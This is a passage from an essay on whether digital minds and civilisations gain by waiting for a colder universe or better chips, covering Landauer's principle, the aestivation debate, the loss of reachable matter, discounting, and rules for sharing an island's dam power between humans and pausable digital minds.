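- a memory tape, which gradually fills with random bits as a computer makes errors
- an energy store, which can supply a lot of work but can't take in disorder
- an infinite bath, whose temperature T falls over time, standing for the background radiation
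- a machine that moves disorder from the tape into the bath

Only the bath can take in disorder, so by Landauer's principle the store has to supply this much work to erase N random bits:

W = NkT ln 2

With a fixed amount of work W, the number of bits N is proportional to 1/T, so the computer can erase more bits if it waits for the bath to cool.

The universe today is full of matter far from its maximum entropy. This matter can absorb the disorder from erasing bits at the usual rate of one bit of negentropy per bit erased, however warm the sky is. It is therefore a mistake to assume that every store is like the one in the model.

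Suppose a digital mind has a charged battery and a well-insulated block of cold rock. If it uses the battery to erase bits and releases the heat into the open sky, it loses that energy. If it releases the heat into the rock instead, it can use the stored heat to run an engine once the sky is much colder. With ideal equipment, each bit it erases now then reduces the number it can erase later by one, rather than by 10<sup>30</sup>.

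Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting is beneficial only if a civilisation meets two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from losing negentropy on its own. It must also have brought all that matter to equilibrium by using up every difference within it, so that the only difference left to exploit is between the matter and the colder sky.

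For that final stage, they calculate how many bits the civilisation can erase. Suppose its matter has temperature T<sub>R</sub> and takes C joules to warm by one kelvin. As the matter cools from a temperature T′ by a small amount dT′, it releases heat C dT′, and an ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T′ of this into work. Adding up the work until the matter is as cold as the sky, then dividing by kT ln 2, gives

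N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T<sub>R</sub>/T − 1 − ln(T<sub>R</sub>/T))

Suppose the matter and the sky start at the same temperature, and the sky then cools to a sixteenth of that temperature. The table shows how much the civilisation can erase depending on when it runs its engine.

| When the civilisation runs its engine | Bits erased, in units of C/(k ln 2) |
|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 12.2 |
| Each time the sky's temperature halves | 1.2 |
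| A hundred times, at equal percentage drops | 0.04 |

Waiting helps at this stage because if a civilisation runs its engine often, it lets heat escape while the sky is still nearly as warm as its matter. But it need not wait if unclaimed matter is still within reach. It could use that matter to build an insulated container, trap some of the cold background radiation inside and use that radiation as a new place to put disorder. Bennett and colleagues therefore see the cooling sky as a reason to take control of more matter.

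They also warn that their model leaves out some of the physics of the far future. If a civilisation could exchange heat with only a finite amount of radiation, both their conclusions and those of Sandberg and colleagues might fail. Insulation is another weak point. A block of rock that has absorbed waste heat slowly leaks it into a colder sky, whereas a battery can hold energy without being warm. The case for saving the battery therefore gets stronger as the wait gets longer.

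Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that their summary of the argument was fair, and the original authors helped them by email, but this doesn't mean those authors accepted the objection. The original authors do not appear to have published a reply. In a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sandberg still imagined making a deal to sleep for a billion or a trillion years, until the universe suited him better. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, describes the best time to compute as disputed.

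### Better machines and colder surroundings

The refutation doesn't affect the digital minds that pause for better chips. They gain because engineers learn to waste less energy, which would happen even if the universe stayed at the same temperature. Present chips use so much more energy than Landauer's minimum that a colder universe would save them almost nothing. Better chips double the value of a stored kilowatt-hour in two and a half years on the island, whereas the cooling universe would take about 12 billion years to do so, even if Sandberg and colleagues were right.

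A mind that wants colder surroundings can also move instead of waiting. Garrett calculates that a computer near Landauer's minimum could erase thirty times as many bits per joule at 10 kelvin as at room temperature. An object 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth would settle at about 12 kelvin. But cold surfaces radiate heat slowly, so the computer would need much larger radiators, saving energy but using far more material. Radiating 2 kilowatts of heat takes about 2 square metres of thin panel at room temperature and about 85 hectares at 12 kelvin.

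A digital mind on a reversible computer could also save energy by running more slowly instead of pausing. Under a rough rule in Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, halving its speed would halve the negentropy used per operation, so it would use a quarter of the power. A fixed stock of negentropy would then last four times as long and support twice as much thinking. Hanson therefore expects aliens to run slowly but start as soon as possible. Humans can't slow themselves down in this way to make their food last longer.

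The most important result for sharing resources is that using energy early doesn't by itself prevent 10<sup>30</sup> times as much later computing. It can still prevent some, because humans and most digital minds on Earth release their heat into the open sky, where nobody can recover it. Whether this takes anything from later minds depends on what would have happened otherwise. Sunlight that falls on a potato field will leave Earth as heat whether or not anyone eats the potatoes. A human who lives on those potatoes takes nothing from the far future unless somebody could have captured and stored the light, or stopped the Sun from burning.

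### What is lost during the wait

Stars keep shining while their owners sleep, so waiting to use them loses some energy. If the stars burned out, an owner who can use only starlight would lose all the energy they could have got from them, but one who can turn any kind of matter into energy would lose very little, because so little of a star's mass turns into light.

The larger loss from waiting comes from distance, because the expansion of the universe will isolate a typical cluster of galaxies from the others in about 120 billion years. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, a civilisation that started early and travelled at 99% of the speed of light could reach nearly 70,000 times as much matter as one supercluster contains. If it stayed at home and waited instead, it would lose access to almost all of that matter. Sending the matter home would also waste most of it. Even with ideal rockets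 and colonists travelling at the speed of light, only 7.7% of the reachable mass would remain.

Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect civilisations to expand first and sleep afterwards. But one of these authors admits in *Hidden universal expansion* that even sleeping civilisations should have machines collecting gas between galaxies and stopping stars from drifting away. One reader of Sandberg and colleagues argued that the losses without such machines would be astronomical, even if small compared with the gain from waiting, so we should expect to see civilisations trying to prevent them. These losses count for more after the refutation, because there is no longer a 10<sup>30</sup>-fold gain to make up for them.

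A paused owner also has to trust somebody to guard the stock. In its summary of an earlier interview with Sandberg, 80,000 Hours notes that there is no point in waking up to find that another civilisation has used up the energy. On the island, the 175,200 kilowatt-hours that one digital mind saves in ten years could supply all hundred humans with basic electricity for 73 days. In a bad winter they would be tempted to take it. The paused mind couldn't notice or object, so it would need a contract that someone else was willing to enforce.

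Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automatic systems on guard, which might stop younger civilisations from launching self-copying probes to colonise large regions. This would keep the sleepers' property from minds that are awake and may need it. Most legal systems let people own land they don't farm, but many also let someone who has occupied neglected land for long enough claim it. A rule for digital minds would have to specify how long a paused owner can keep a stock that others need.

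### How much to discount the future

People often discount future benefits, valuing them less than the same benefits today, because they are impatient or might never receive them. Pausing removes most of the reason for impatience. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a wait of any length can seem like an instant to a mind that sleeps through it. But the risk of losing the stored resources grows with every calendar year, whether or not their owner is awake.

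Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody steals a paused mind's stock. After ten years, the mind has only a 35% chance of still owning it. If the stock could then do 16 times as much computing as it could today, the expected amount of computing would be 5.6 times today's. A mind that wanted the most computing on average would wait, but one that cared more about having anything to live on could reasonably refuse to wait.

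Waiting for a colder universe would require far more security. Even if Sandberg and colleagues were right about the physics, the value of a joule would grow by only about six billionths of a percent a year, so any higher discount rate would make waiting a mistake. To have an even chance of surviving for 270 billion years, a stock of energy would need an annual risk of loss below one in 390 billion. Sandberg and colleagues cite a calculation that a system could have some chance of lasting forever if it kept adding backup copies, even slowly, but backup copies of a mind would not protect the energy needed to run it.

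Sandberg and colleagues also cite the philosopher John Broome's argument that it may make sense to discount the prices of commodities but not wellbeing itself. On the island, for example, a kilowatt-hour of electricity will give a digital mind 32% more computing next year than it does today, but it will heat a human's house no better. A single discount rate for everyone's electricity would therefore be wrong for at least one group. An official could instead work out how well each inhabitant would live in each year, then decide whether a good year later should count for less than a good year now.

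### Granting a stock, a flow or a flow that inhabitants can save

An official could hand over ten years' resources at the start, supply them as a steady flow that is lost if unused, or supply them as a flow that the recipient may save. The table shows how much life at the basic standard each inhabitant could get from the same ten years' resources, assuming nothing spoils or is stolen.

| Rule | Human | Digital mind |
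|---|---|---|
| A stock at the start | 10 years | up to 160 years |
| A flow that lapses | 10 years | about 54 years |
| A flow that can be saved | 10 years | up to 160 years |

A stock suits digital minds much better than humans. Ten years' food for one human, at 3,000 kilocalories a day, is about three tonnes of dry grain, which she would have to protect from damp and rats. If she ate too much of it in the early years, or lost some in a flood, she would starve before the next delivery. A digital mind that runs low can pause until more energy arrives. But a stock does protect humans from one problem with equal flows, which is that digital minds can increase their total share by copying themselves. They can't do this if the official divides the stock once and gives nothing extra to copies.

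A flow of resources that expires if unused suits humans, who need food and power every day. Digital minds can't save their resources and wait for better chips, although they still benefit from improvements while they run. The rule also discourages them from pausing when it would help everyone. During the drought, a mind that paused for half the year would permanently lose its electricity for those months, so it would have no reason to volunteer.

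Letting recipients save their flow solves this problem, but only if the savings are physically stored or someone has enough spare resources to return them later. If all hundred digital minds pause for ten years and let others use their power, they are owed 17.5 million kilowatt-hours, more than six and a half years of the dam's entire output. When the digital minds wake up, their normal entitlement takes 200 kilowatts and the humans still need the other 100, so no power is left to settle the debt. The official would have to cut off the humans or break her promise to the digital minds.

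She could avoid this by letting digital minds save only as much energy as the reservoir can hold without flooding farmland, or as much as borrowers can return from their spare power. In a drought, humans would have first claim on the flow because they can't pause, and each digital mind that paused would receive a credit within that limit. This would give humans security while letting digital minds use their energy later, on better machines. But the digital minds would bear more of the risk, because their share would depend on someone remembering to wake them.
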